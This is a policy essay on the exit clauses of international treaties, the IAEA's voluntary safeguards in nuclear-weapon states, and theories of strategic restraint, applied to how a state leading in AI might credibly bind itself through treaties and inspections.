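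Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, give the most developed version of the defence. They study escape clauses, which let a government temporarily suspend its obligations without leaving the agreement. In their model, two governments first bargain over the penalty for using the clause and then repeatedly set trade barriers, while unpredictable lobbying at home sometimes makes compliance politically impossible. A moderate penalty works best. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the whole agreement. With a moderate penalty, that government escapes for one round, accepts the penalty, and returns with its reputation intact. This flexibility also makes the initial deal easier to reach.

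Rosendorff and Milner's result depends on the government returning to compliance after a lapse. The other side tolerates the lapse because it expects to gain from later rounds and may want to use the escape clause itself. If an AI leader could use a single lapse to gain an irreversible lead, it would have no reason to pay the penalty and return to compliance. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, such as those from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, have no such escape clause.

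States write exits into most of their treaties. In a random sample of 142 agreements that Helfer cites, 60 percent had a withdrawal clause, including nearly all the human rights agreements but fewer than half of the security agreements. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a book on treaty design, adds that the typical agreement in her sample also has a fixed term. She observes that this fits badly with the idea that states make their commitments credible by tying their hands. Her explanation is that governments adapt each treaty to the problem it has to solve. Exits could still do harm in some treaties, and by her reasoning a treaty with a state that leads in AI would need a design suited to that state's unusually large temptation to withdraw.

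States include withdrawal clauses in treaties more often than they use them. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded in that period, or 3.5 percent, had lost any members. Many withdrawals were also routine, as when a state replaced an old labour convention with a newer one. Averell Schmidt, a political scientist, counted only cases in which a state left on its own while the other parties stayed, and found 572 from 1945 to 2010. These low rates are encouraging, but for most of the treaties, no party had much to gain by leaving.

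The timing rules in a withdrawal clause matter as much as the right to withdraw. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, reports Koremenos's finding that treaties that guard against cheating tend to have longer notice periods, while treaties that guard against a later change of mind tend to have longer waiting periods, during which no party may give notice. Under the Paris climate agreement, for example, no party could give notice for the first three years. The fear about a state leading in AI is that it will change its mind once it is stronger, so a waiting period covering the years of fastest growth would address that fear more directly than a longer notice period.

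A state leading in AI may not agree to a strict withdrawal clause. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (Meyer, 2010) argues that a state that expects to grow stronger loses more by accepting a treaty that is hard to leave, since it could strike a better bargain later. Such a state will therefore often demand either an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. The AI leader would want an easy exit so that it could renegotiate from a stronger position, and weaker states would fear the exit for the same reason. They could try to bargain for a stricter clause, but only while they still had something to offer.

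### Leaving arms control treaties

The main arms control departures since 2001 followed the notice rules fairly closely, with North Korea's as the exception.

| Treaty | State leaving | Notice | End of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | United States | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | North Korea | 12 March 1993, revived 10 January 2003 | Disputed |
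| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | United States | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | United States | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Russia | 18 June 2021 | 18 December 2021 |
| Landmine ban | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Landmine ban | Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Landmine ban | Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

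The ABM Treaty is the closest precedent for a state that leads in AI. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide missile defences, so that neither could hope to strike first and block the retaliation. By 2001 the Soviet Union was gone and the United States had no equal. That year President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the treaty's supreme interests clause, citing terrorists and hostile states that were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. He did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. The United States withdrew lawfully because it had decided that the limits no longer suited it.

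The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty had few immediate consequences. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 the two countries signed a new agreement to reduce their deployed warheads. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. A day later, the United States broke ground in Alaska for its new interceptors. A more serious consequence may have come in 2018, when Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. But Russia might have built some of them anyway, and a penalty sixteen years later would have done little to deter the government that withdrew.

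North Korea shows how a state can exploit the details of a notice period. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), it said in 1993 that it was leaving the NPT because of a large American and South Korean military exercise and a demand by international inspectors for special access. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, on the grounds that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

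The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but does not mention pausing one. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993 rather than pausing it, it needed to give three months' notice again. The other parties never agreed on whether it had left. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, when it also demanded that North Korea take back its withdrawal. North Korea had made the plutonium in a reactor it ran while it was a member, and the exit clause did not require it to give up anything it had built up under the treaty. Ford, a former official on the US National Security Council staff, warns that such departures can push neighbouring states to seek their own nuclear weapons, and notes that other governments, including Iran's, have since threatened to withdraw.

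The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States concluded that Russia had broken it by testing and deploying a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice under the supreme interests clause and also suspended its own obligations because of the alleged breach. Russia then suspended its obligations too. Neither side accepted that it had to comply during the treaty's last six months, so the notice period did little to prolong the limits. In 2017 the Pentagon had begun research, which the treaty allowed, on a missile of the forbidden type, and it flight-tested one sixteen days after the treaty ended.

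The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. A party could leave without claiming any threat to its supreme interests, but it had to give six months' notice, and the remaining members then had to hold a conference. The United States gave notice, complaining that Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. At the conference in July 2020, its allies expressed regret but could not persuade it to stay. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their images to the United States. Their answers did not satisfy Russia, and it also left.

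New START, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, expired on 5 February 2026. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, although it had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the step legally invalid. Russia stopped sharing data but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for one more year if the United States did the same, but the two governments made no formal agreement. Both had known the expiry date for five years without agreeing on a successor treaty.

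The landmine ban has a stricter exit clause than any of these. A state must fully explain its reasons and wait six months, and if it is at war when the six months end, it remains a member until the war is over. In 2025 five neighbours of Russia, which never joined the ban, gave notice, citing the danger of a Russian attack. All five left while still at peace, and the wartime rule encouraged some of them to do so, because they could not have left during a war. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, but it stopped complying and declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention. Several members objected that the convention does not allow this.

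The notice period gave diplomats enough time to stop a withdrawal in only one of these cases, North Korea's in 1993. In the others, the notice period ended without stopping the withdrawal. The United States had little reason to cut its notice short in 2002 or 2019, because a few months made little difference to weapons that take years to develop.

### What leavers lose

A withdrawal clause makes leaving lawful, but the other parties can still resent it. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, used UN records of treaty ratifications to compare how often members and non-members of a treaty ratified other agreements with a departing state, before and after it left. He analysed only the first state to leave each treaty, to avoid counting states that merely followed another out, which gave him 222 cases.

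After a state withdrew from a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. Non-members did not react noticeably, although they had the same information. Schmidt concludes that states respond more to their own experience of a broken commitment than to a general reputation for unreliability. The effect was larger when the withdrawal attracted more attention. After withdrawals from security and economic treaties, it also spread to agreements on other subjects. When France left NATO's agreement on the status of foreign forces in 1966, for example, its allies reacted angrily and tried to punish it, even though they had known of its intentions.

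Schmidt's results give weaker states some guidance on who should receive an AI leader's promise. If only a treaty's other members penalize a state for leaving, a pledge made in a treaty with a hundred other states puts a hundred relationships at risk, compared with one for a pledge to a single rival. But losing about one agreement in thirteen with each of them would not deter a state that expected to gain a decisive advantage. Schmidt's measure also counts every ratification equally, whether the treaty concerns nuclear weapons or postal rates.

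Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations*, studied 488 departures from international organizations since 1914. They write that many governments leave to force a reform and later return, and that leaving often hurts the government that does it. In an earlier book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), they found that states that left were less likely to win election to the UN Security Council and that other states signed fewer treaties with them. The material losses from leaving economic organizations were limited on average, partly because states tend to leave when they have little to lose. The United States and China hold permanent seats on the Council, so the election penalty does not apply to them.

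A powerful state may even gain by withdrawing. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that organizations seem more likely to survive after an economically powerful member leaves, often because they reform or the member comes back. In later work, Schmidt found that a withdrawal speeds up reform of the abandoned treaty but hinders reform of other treaties. Both results are consistent with the remaining members changing the rules to win back a state they need. A state that leads in AI would have more of this bargaining power than most, and could expect other members to try to win it back as well as criticize it.

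### Exit terms in AI treaties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States was among the early signatories. The treaty, called the Framework Convention, requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A party can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the withdrawal takes effect a little over three months after it gives notice.

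An AI leader would rarely need to withdraw from the convention. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. National defence is entirely outside its scope. As expected under the insurance argument, these exemptions made it easier for states with armies and intelligence services to sign. They also exclude most of what a weaker state would fear from the leader, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or a disarming strike, and the leader does not have to give notice to rely on them.

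Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would restrict the training of powerful AI systems and place large collections of AI chips under international monitoring. It has no general exemption for national security, since a military project could be as dangerous as a commercial one.

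The draft keeps the supreme interests formula but extends the notice period to twelve months. During that time, the withdrawing state must help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves, which includes giving up or disabling its large chip clusters. The remaining parties may still act against it after it leaves if they have evidence that it is trying to build such AI. This would close the gap that North Korea used, because a state could not spend years building up its capacity inside the treaty and then keep that capacity when it withdrew.

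| | Council of Europe convention | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Largely exempt | No general exemption |
| Reason for leaving | None required | Threat to supreme interests, as judged by the leaver |
| Notice | About three months | Twelve months |
| Conditions of leaving | None | Give up the means to build dangerous AI |

MIRI's terms are much better for a weaker state, but they depend on enforcement. A state that leaves because it wants to build superintelligence has a strong reason to refuse to disable its chips. The other parties would then have to compel it, by sabotage or force if necessary, and they could not do that to a dominant state. The terms might work if the treaty took effect before any state was dominant and prevented one from becoming so. They would also make a refusal obvious early in the notice period, when the other parties still had most of a year to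 respond.

Investment treaties are a milder model. Helfer notes that many protect existing investments for another ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. An AI treaty could also protect states that had relied on it, for instance by requiring a leading state that withdraws to keep supplying the systems that run their hospitals and power grids. A state willing to break its main promise could break this one too, but it might find this one easier to keep.

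### How much AI progress fits into a notice period

Diplomats chose notice periods of three, six and twelve months for technologies that change over years, but AI changes faster. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tracks their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on some new tasks.

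At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2 raised to the power *m*/3.6 over *m* months.

| Notice period | Growth in time horizon | What a 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 272 hours, or nearly seven working weeks |

At the current rate of progress, a dominant state that gave twelve months' notice before leaving a treaty would leave with AI systems able to handle tasks ten times as long as when it gave notice. In March 2025, METR estimated that this task length was doubling about every seven months, which would have meant a 3.3-fold increase over the same notice period.

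These figures apply to a treaty that restricts how the leader uses AI but lets it keep improving its systems. A treaty like MIRI's, which restricts development itself, should keep capabilities roughly constant during the notice period, and the danger would then be how fast the departing state could catch up afterwards. A tenfold longer time horizon also doesn't make a state ten times as powerful. If the rival's systems improve at the same rate, the ratio between the two sides stays the same, and Fearon's argument that armies absorb new technology slowly also applies. The table shows how outdated the weaker state's assessment of the danger will be by the time the leader is free to act.

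A weaker state can use the notice period to disconnect the leader's systems from its ministries, look for allies and restart shelved programmes. Some of this takes weeks, but building a nuclear deterrent takes years. North Korea had a working reactor and still needed nearly four years to test a weapon after it revived its withdrawal notice. A state that would need that long to protect itself gains little from twelve months' notice, and it should be wary of giving up anything it could not rebuild within the notice period.

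The leader also chooses when the notice period begins. It can prepare in secret, as far as the treaty allows, and announce its withdrawal when it is nearly ready, much as the United States had a missile to test within weeks of the INF Treaty's end. It may also break the treaty without waiting for the notice period to end. Waiting six months made little difference to American missile defence in 2002, but an AI leader has far more to gain by breaking the treaty on the first day if six months would triple its systems' capabilities and it fears that a rival will use the delay to catch up or attack.

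## Voluntary safeguards in nuclear-weapon states

A notice period is more useful to a weaker state if it can also see what the AI leader is building while the treaty lasts. Powerful states rarely admit foreign inspectors voluntarily, but all five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have done so since the 1980s. Each has signed a voluntary offer agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear material around the world. Under the agreement, the IAEA can inspect civil facilities that the state has chosen to list, and the state can later remove them from the list.

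### Why the treaty exempts five states

The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and to show that they are keeping this promise, they must accept safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The Arms Control Association points out that the treaty does not require the five to have safeguards agreements. The five did not promise to forgo nuclear weapons, so an inspector who caught one of them moving plutonium from a power station to a weapons plant would not have found a breach.

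In 1967, Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states worked undisturbed. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation recounts the dispute in its edition of the *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. By the end of that year, these countries' complaints had become a serious obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 2 December, President Johnson announced that the United States would let the IAEA apply safeguards to all US nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The bureau considers the two offers instrumental in bringing the main industrial countries into the treaty, and West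 Germany and Japan publicly stressed their importance.

The preamble to the American agreement gives the same commercial reason. The United States offered an assurance only about trade. It promised to accept some of the same inconvenience as its competitors and did not suggest that inspections would limit its nuclear arsenal.

### How the American agreement works

The US safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force in December 1980. The United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities that have no connection to activities of "direct national security significance", and the United States alone decides which facilities qualify. The first list had more than 200. By 2008 it had about 265, according to *International Safeguards*, a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses most of the facilities.

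The IAEA alone decides which of the listed facilities to inspect, although it has to consider the American government's duty to treat competing firms alike. It could not have inspected them all, because the American and British offers covered as many facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states had, and full inspection would have doubled its safeguards budget. Australia proposed concentrating on plants that had an advanced design or faced strong international competition, and the IAEA agreed. In 1981 it began with two power reactors and a plant that made reactor fuel, and until 1988 it switched to different facilities about every two years.

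Once the IAEA has selected a facility, the operator describes the plant and its flow of material in a confidential questionnaire and agrees with the NRC and the IAEA on how inspections will work. Inspectors then examine records, measure material, take samples and service their own equipment. They must use the same procedures as at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states. But they usually announce their visits, an NRC employee normally accompanies them, and the government can reject individual inspectors and conceal anything it considers sensitive. For some listed facilities, the IAEA chooses a lighter arrangement in which the operator keeps records and sends reports but receives no routine inspections.

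The United States can remove a facility from the list at any time. If the IAEA has selected that facility, the United States should give advance notice and state how much material is there, but in exceptional circumstances it can skip the notice. It can also leave the facility on the list and move the material elsewhere in the country, as long as it tells the IAEA beforehand. Safeguards on the material end when the material leaves the facility. The agreement does not require a reason in either case, and the IAEA cannot refuse.

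States sometimes remove plants from their safeguards lists for innocent reasons. In 1983 the United States listed a new uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, and inspectors gained limited unannounced access to its centrifuge halls. Two years later the Department of Energy cancelled the project, moved the material out and took the plant off the list.

The agreement lasts as long as the United States belongs to the NPT. Either side can ask for changes and, if they cannot agree, end the agreement on six months' notice. The United States has little need to end it, because it can empty the list while the agreement remains in force.

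### How the five offers differ

Britain's agreement was the first to take effect, on 14 August 1978, according to *BREXATOM* (2019), a study of Britain's departure from Euratom, the European nuclear community. The American agreement followed in 1980, the French in 1981, the Soviet in 1985 and the Chinese in 1989. The American and British offers cover all civil facilities except those that affect national security. The UK government (2018) kept this scope in the agreement it signed to replace the original once Britain left Euratom. The French, Russian and Chinese offers cover only what each government designates.

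Hiroshima Prefecture's 2026 review of nuclear policy lists the facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024. It also compares the five states' Additional Protocols, separate agreements that give the IAEA more information and access.

| State | Facilities under IAEA safeguards, 2024 | Extra access for inspectors under the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 store | Similar to non-nuclear-weapon states, except for national security |
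| Britain | 1 enrichment plant, 2 stores | Limited |
| France | 1 enrichment plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 fuel plant | Limited |
| Russia | 1 store | None |
| China | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | None |

These ten facilities were less than 1 percent of the 1,388 nuclear facilities and other locations under IAEA safeguards worldwide that year. India, which never joined the NPT, had 16 facilities under safeguards by itself.

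France and Britain accept more inspection than a count of facilities suggests. Euratom inspects all French civil sites that hold nuclear material. In 2024 the IAEA also made ten visits, totalling 61 person-days, to the three French plants it inspects, which include the large reprocessing works at La Hague. In Britain it carried out 31 inspections in 2025 at four facilities on two sites, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*.

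Britain also reports on far more than the IAEA inspects. According to ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, ONR sends the IAEA accounts and basic design information for every facility on offer, whether or not the IAEA has selected it. In 2025 it sent more than a thousand reports with about 500,000 lines of data. In the United States, only four selected facilities were sending accounts in 2008.

The IAEA drew up its model Additional Protocol in 1997, after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. States that adopt it must declare more activities, such as nuclear fuel cycle research and the manufacture of nuclear equipment, and must give inspectors wider access. The United States adopted the full text but added a national security exclusion like the one in its 1980 agreement. It was the first nuclear-weapon state to accept access provisions like those for states without nuclear weapons.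 It signed in 1998, but the Senate did not consent until 2004, Congress passed the necessary law in 2006, and the protocol took effect only in 2009. A state leading in AI could take just as long if its legislature had to approve inspections.

The wider access under additional protocols helps inspectors find secret nuclear work in non-nuclear-weapon states, but in the five nuclear-weapon states it mainly helps them check on other countries. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) explains that the agency uses the protocols in those five states to seek information that could strengthen its conclusions about states under full safeguards. For instance, an exporter's records can reveal a purchase that the buyer did not declare.

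### What Britain took out of safeguards

Britain's published records show how one state has used its right to withdraw nuclear material from safeguards. In 1989 a minister confirmed that Britain had withdrawn some material permanently and some temporarily, for processing in plants outside safeguards (Hansard, *HC Deb 15 June 1989 vol 154 c484W*). He declined to give details of the permanent withdrawals, saying this would not be in the public interest. By January 1994 the government had given notice of 571 withdrawals since May 1979, or about 39 a year (Hansard, *Safeguards Agreement*). Most involved sending material to defence ministry sites.

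In 1998 a new British government announced that it would withdraw from safeguards only small quantities of material unsuitable for weapons, and would publish the details. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2025 from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025* lists traces of plutonium and uranium for laboratory work and 408 kilograms of depleted uranium in shielding containers, but no enriched uranium. The depleted uranium accounted for 26 notices, so the number of notices is a poor guide to what a state is doing.

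Britain changed its policy in 1998 but kept its right to withdraw material for national security reasons, so a later government could reverse the change without breaking the safeguards agreement. Publication makes a reversal harder to hide, and in this respect British practice is better than the text of the agreement.

### What the agreements require

The American agreement gives the clearest picture of what a state takes on and what it keeps.

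| The United States must | The United States remains free to |
|---|---|
| Give the IAEA a list of civil facilities | Decide alone which facilities belong on the list |
| Admit inspectors to the facilities that the IAEA selects | Remove any facility from the list |
| Keep accounts of the material under safeguards | Move that material to any site, including a weapons plant |
| Notify the IAEA before withdrawing material | Withdraw it without giving a reason |
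| Accept binding arbitration of most disputes | Make nuclear weapons at sites outside the agreement |

The United States would break the agreement if it blocked an inspection or secretly removed material from a selected facility. The IAEA's governing board could then demand a remedy and could report the violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. A tribunal can settle other disputes, but it cannot review the board's findings of non-compliance.

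The IAEA words its yearly conclusions about the five nuclear-weapon states carefully. For 2023 it found that nuclear material in the selected facilities had either remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow. It added that no material had left these facilities in France, Russia or Britain, which implies that some had in China and the United States. Those withdrawals may have been harmless, but the IAEA's conclusion would have been the same if the material had gone into warheads. By contrast, for 74 of the states under full safeguards, it could conclude that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use.

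### Are the offers only symbolic?

Many states without nuclear weapons want the five to accept more safeguards. At an NPT meeting in 2025, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called on the five to accept the same comprehensive safeguards as everyone else. It has a good case if the aim is equality. Ten facilities are a small share of the burden, and a state that can end an inspection whenever it likes has little to fear from it. The IAEA also chooses facilities for reasons other than catching the five cheating. It considers whether an inspection would meet an obligation under another agreement, give its staff useful experience with new methods or equipment, or save money by checking material before the state exports it.

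The offers look better when judged by their original purpose. They helped to persuade Japan and West Germany, which both had the industry to build nuclear weapons, to join a treaty that forbids them from doing so. The inspections that followed were much less extensive than Johnson had implied, but this was partly the other countries' choice, since Australia and its supporters proposed full inspections for only some plants. They wanted to remove a competitive disadvantage at an affordable cost, and a few inspections at the most competitive plants were a reasonable way to do that.

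The IAEA has also gained experience. Nuclear-weapon states have some of the most advanced and sensitive plants, and inspectors can try out methods there before using them in countries where the result matters more. At Portsmouth they could practise unannounced visits to centrifuge halls. ONR's *Annual report and accounts 2024 2025 published* (2025) mentions a new IAEA training centre at Britain's Capenhurst enrichment site, where inspectors will learn to detect the diversion and secret production of weapons material.

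The 1980 American agreement was designed to satisfy commercial competitors, but it later came to support a promise of restraint, which its drafters had not planned. In September 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would put nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards, to show that it would not turn the material back into weapons. The United States then submitted highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford, at least partly under the 1980 agreement. Britain has taken a smaller step by agreeing with the IAEA to designate a store at Sellafield for inspection, so that its civil plutonium stays under safeguards when workers begin repackaging it for long-term storage. Russia and China have not matched the American or British offers in more than thirty years.

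The offers therefore had only a symbolic effect on nuclear arsenals, as critics say. A weaker state that wanted protection from American weapons gained almost nothing from inspections of American fuel plants. The offers were worth more to countries that wanted fair competition and a better-trained inspectorate.

### A voluntary offer for AI

A state that leads in AI could make the same kind of offer to an international inspectorate, which governments would first have to create. The terms might look like this.

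| Step | American nuclear agreement | Equivalent for an AI leader |
|---|---|---|
| List | Civil nuclear facilities | Civil data centres above a set size, and civil models trained with more than a set amount of computing |
| Exclusion | Direct national security significance, as judged by the United States | The same, as judged by the leader |
| Selection | The IAEA chooses from the list | The inspectorate chooses from the list |
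| Inspection | Records, measurements and samples | Chip counts, power use and records of computing jobs; tests of models and checks that companies are using the versions tested |
| Removal | Notice to the IAEA, except in exceptional circumstances | Notice before moving chips to military use or giving a listed model to the armed forces |

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organization for civilian AI. It would certify whether each state's regulation met common standards, and states could refuse to import goods that depended on AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Like the nuclear offers, the plan exempts military activities, but it examines how governments regulate AI instead of inspecting particular sites, and it adds a commercial penalty. MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter than either because it covers military projects and does not let a state choose which large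 chip clusters to declare.

If the leader made a voluntary offer, its motive would most likely resemble Johnson's in 1967. It might want other countries to accept inspections of their own AI, or even to give up building the most powerful systems, and those countries would ask why the leader's companies should be exempt. A weaker state could reasonably welcome the offer as fair treatment for its industry, but it would be wrong to treat the offer as compensation for giving up a means of defence.

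Some of the nuclear procedures would work badly for AI. Nuclear accounting relies on material not being in two places at once. If ten kilograms of plutonium leave a store, an inspector can measure the difference. A trained model is a set of files, so the leader could copy a listed model onto a military network, and inspectors who tested the original would notice nothing. The duty to give notice would therefore depend almost entirely on the leader's honesty.

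Like plutonium, a chip moved to a military bunker is missing from the civil site it came from. But an army can use a civil data centre over a network without moving any chips. The agreement would therefore have to define a civil data centre by the work it does, regardless of who owns it. Inspectors would then need to know something about that work, which companies and governments have strong reasons to keep secret. Much would therefore depend on technical methods for checking computing jobs without revealing their contents.

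### What a weaker state could learn from it

Occasional inspections would catch little. Suppose the leader lists 80 data centres, and inspectors visit four of them a year, chosen at random, and never visit exempt military centres. A listed centre that secretly did military work would have a 5 percent chance of a visit in any one year and about a 23 percent chance of at least one visit over five years, and inspectors might miss the work even then.

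Reports from every listed site would be more useful. Suppose sales figures suggest that the leader has 10 million advanced chips and its listed data centres account for 7 million, which leaves about 3 million somewhere else. If a year later the estimated total is 15 million and the listed number is 8 million, the unlisted number has grown to about 7 million, and weaker states have good reason to ask what those chips are for. The calculation depends on the estimate of the total, which would miss any chips that the leader made or bought in secret.

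It would also require every facility on offer to send accounts, as in the British model, and would give the inspectorate the right to publish the totals. The American nuclear agreement forbids the IAEA to pass what it learns to any other state and requires American consent to publish even summaries. If an AI leader copied those rules, the inspectorate might know that the leader was moving its chips to military sites and be unable to warn anyone outside its own governing board.

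Tests of listed models would give weaker states a minimum estimate of the leader's abilities, because the leader's armed forces could presumably use anything its companies had built. The tests would not give a maximum, because an exempt military model might be slightly or far better than the civil ones. A state that feared a disarming strike or an attack on its networks would need to know how much better.

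A large removal from the list could serve as a warning, like a notice of withdrawal from a treaty. This warning would be least reliable in a crisis, when the leader would be most likely to declare exceptional circumstances and move its chips first.

The offer would reveal little about the leader's aims, since a leader that planned to use military AI against its neighbours could also sign and the exemption would cover everything it needed. Suppose a principled leader would make such an offer 95 percent of the time and an opportunist 85 percent. A weaker state that had thought the two equally likely should raise its estimate that the leader is principled only from 50 to 53 percent.

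Clinton's offer of surplus weapons material suggests how an AI leader could make its commitment more credible. It could agree to keep each listed data centre on the list for its working life, or limit the share of its chips it may exempt. It could also let the inspectorate publish the totals and every removal. These terms would remove freedoms that all five nuclear-weapon states kept. An opportunist would be less willing to accept them, so weaker states could learn more about a leader that did.

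## Leading states that offered to bind themselves through institutions

A leading state could go further than a voluntary offer by joining organizations that give other states a say in how it uses its power. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) calls this strategic restraint and argues that it can serve a dominant state's own interests. He developed the theory to explain what states do after winning great wars. Such a victory resembles a lead in AI because both suddenly make one state much stronger than the others.

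### Why a dominant state might limit itself

In Ikenberry's account, the winner of a major war gains a windfall of power. It can dominate other states, abandon them, or try to build a lasting order that they accept.

His argument for building an order is based on the expectation that the winner's advantage will shrink. Suppose a dominant state and its partners divide gains of 100 in each of two periods. The state can use its full strength to take 90 now, but only 30 later, when the others have caught up. If it agrees to rules that give it 70 now and 60 later, it gets 130 in total instead of 120. But if its strength will never fade, it can take 90 twice, and agreeing to the rules would leave it 50 worse off.

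In *Power and liberal order*, Ikenberry (2005) accepts that the United States would have an incentive to reduce its commitments only if its officials thought their country's dominance would last forever. By this reasoning, a state that leads in AI has a motive to restrain itself while it expects others to catch up, but loses that motive once it expects a decisive strategic advantage.

He also assumes that ruling by pressure takes a lot of effort and resources, even for a very strong state. During the occupation of Iraq, the United States had no alliance obligations to call on, so it had to persuade governments one by one to keep their troops there. Weaker states fear that the leader will dominate or abandon them, and this fear gives them reason to resist it.

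Institutions are supposed to calm both fears. They give weaker states regular chances to influence the leader's decisions. Ikenberry also calls them "sticky", because officials and companies build their plans around them and would lose something if the leader left. He compares this with a constitution, which makes losing an election tolerable because the winners cannot use their victory to stay in power permanently. The leader gives up some immediate gains and some freedom of action, and in return the others accept its leadership.

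Ikenberry expects this bargain to be easier when the gap in power is larger, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear. But Cebul and colleagues find that strength makes assurances harder to believe. Both could be right, since a weaker state may want a promise most when it has least reason to trust it. If so, its decision to join the leader's institutions would be evidence of how much it needed protection, but only weak evidence of whether it expected to get any.

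### Why democracy might help

Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this offer more believable than other states can. They make policy in public, which reduces surprises, and they let foreign governments lobby their legislators and officials. By this reasoning, China would find it harder than the United States to reassure others by joining institutions.

Ikenberry's historical cases give this claim mixed support. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the European powers failed to agree on a general security guarantee, and Ikenberry mainly blames governments that could not make binding commitments. Russia's foreign policy, for example, followed the personal and eccentric views of Tsar Alexander I. In 1919 most of the Western victors were democracies, yet that settlement failed too. Ikenberry attributes this largely to President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and to missed opportunities. But the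 US Senate, one of the open institutions that are supposed to make American promises reliable, kept the United States out of the League of Nations.

Openness would also help less with AI than with trade or alliances. A foreign diplomat can follow a tariff bill through Congress but cannot inspect a classified military programme or a company's unreleased model.

### Do institutions restrain the strong?

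Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's account of how victors have used restraint, but doubts that a web of institutions effectively limits a dominant state's power. The institutions may only reflect that power, and may appear to restrain that state because it has not yet strongly wanted to do something they forbid. Glaser (2019) argues that a powerful state cannot effectively limit its ability to use force when the stakes are high enough.

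In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth extend the doubt beyond institutions. They argue that the constraints described in theories of international relations, such as other states joining forces against the strongest, generally do not apply to a state as dominant as the United States was after the Cold War. They also question whether a state has a single reputation that it damages everywhere by breaking one rule. Schmidt gives this second doubt some support, finding that only a treaty's other members penalize a state for leaving it.

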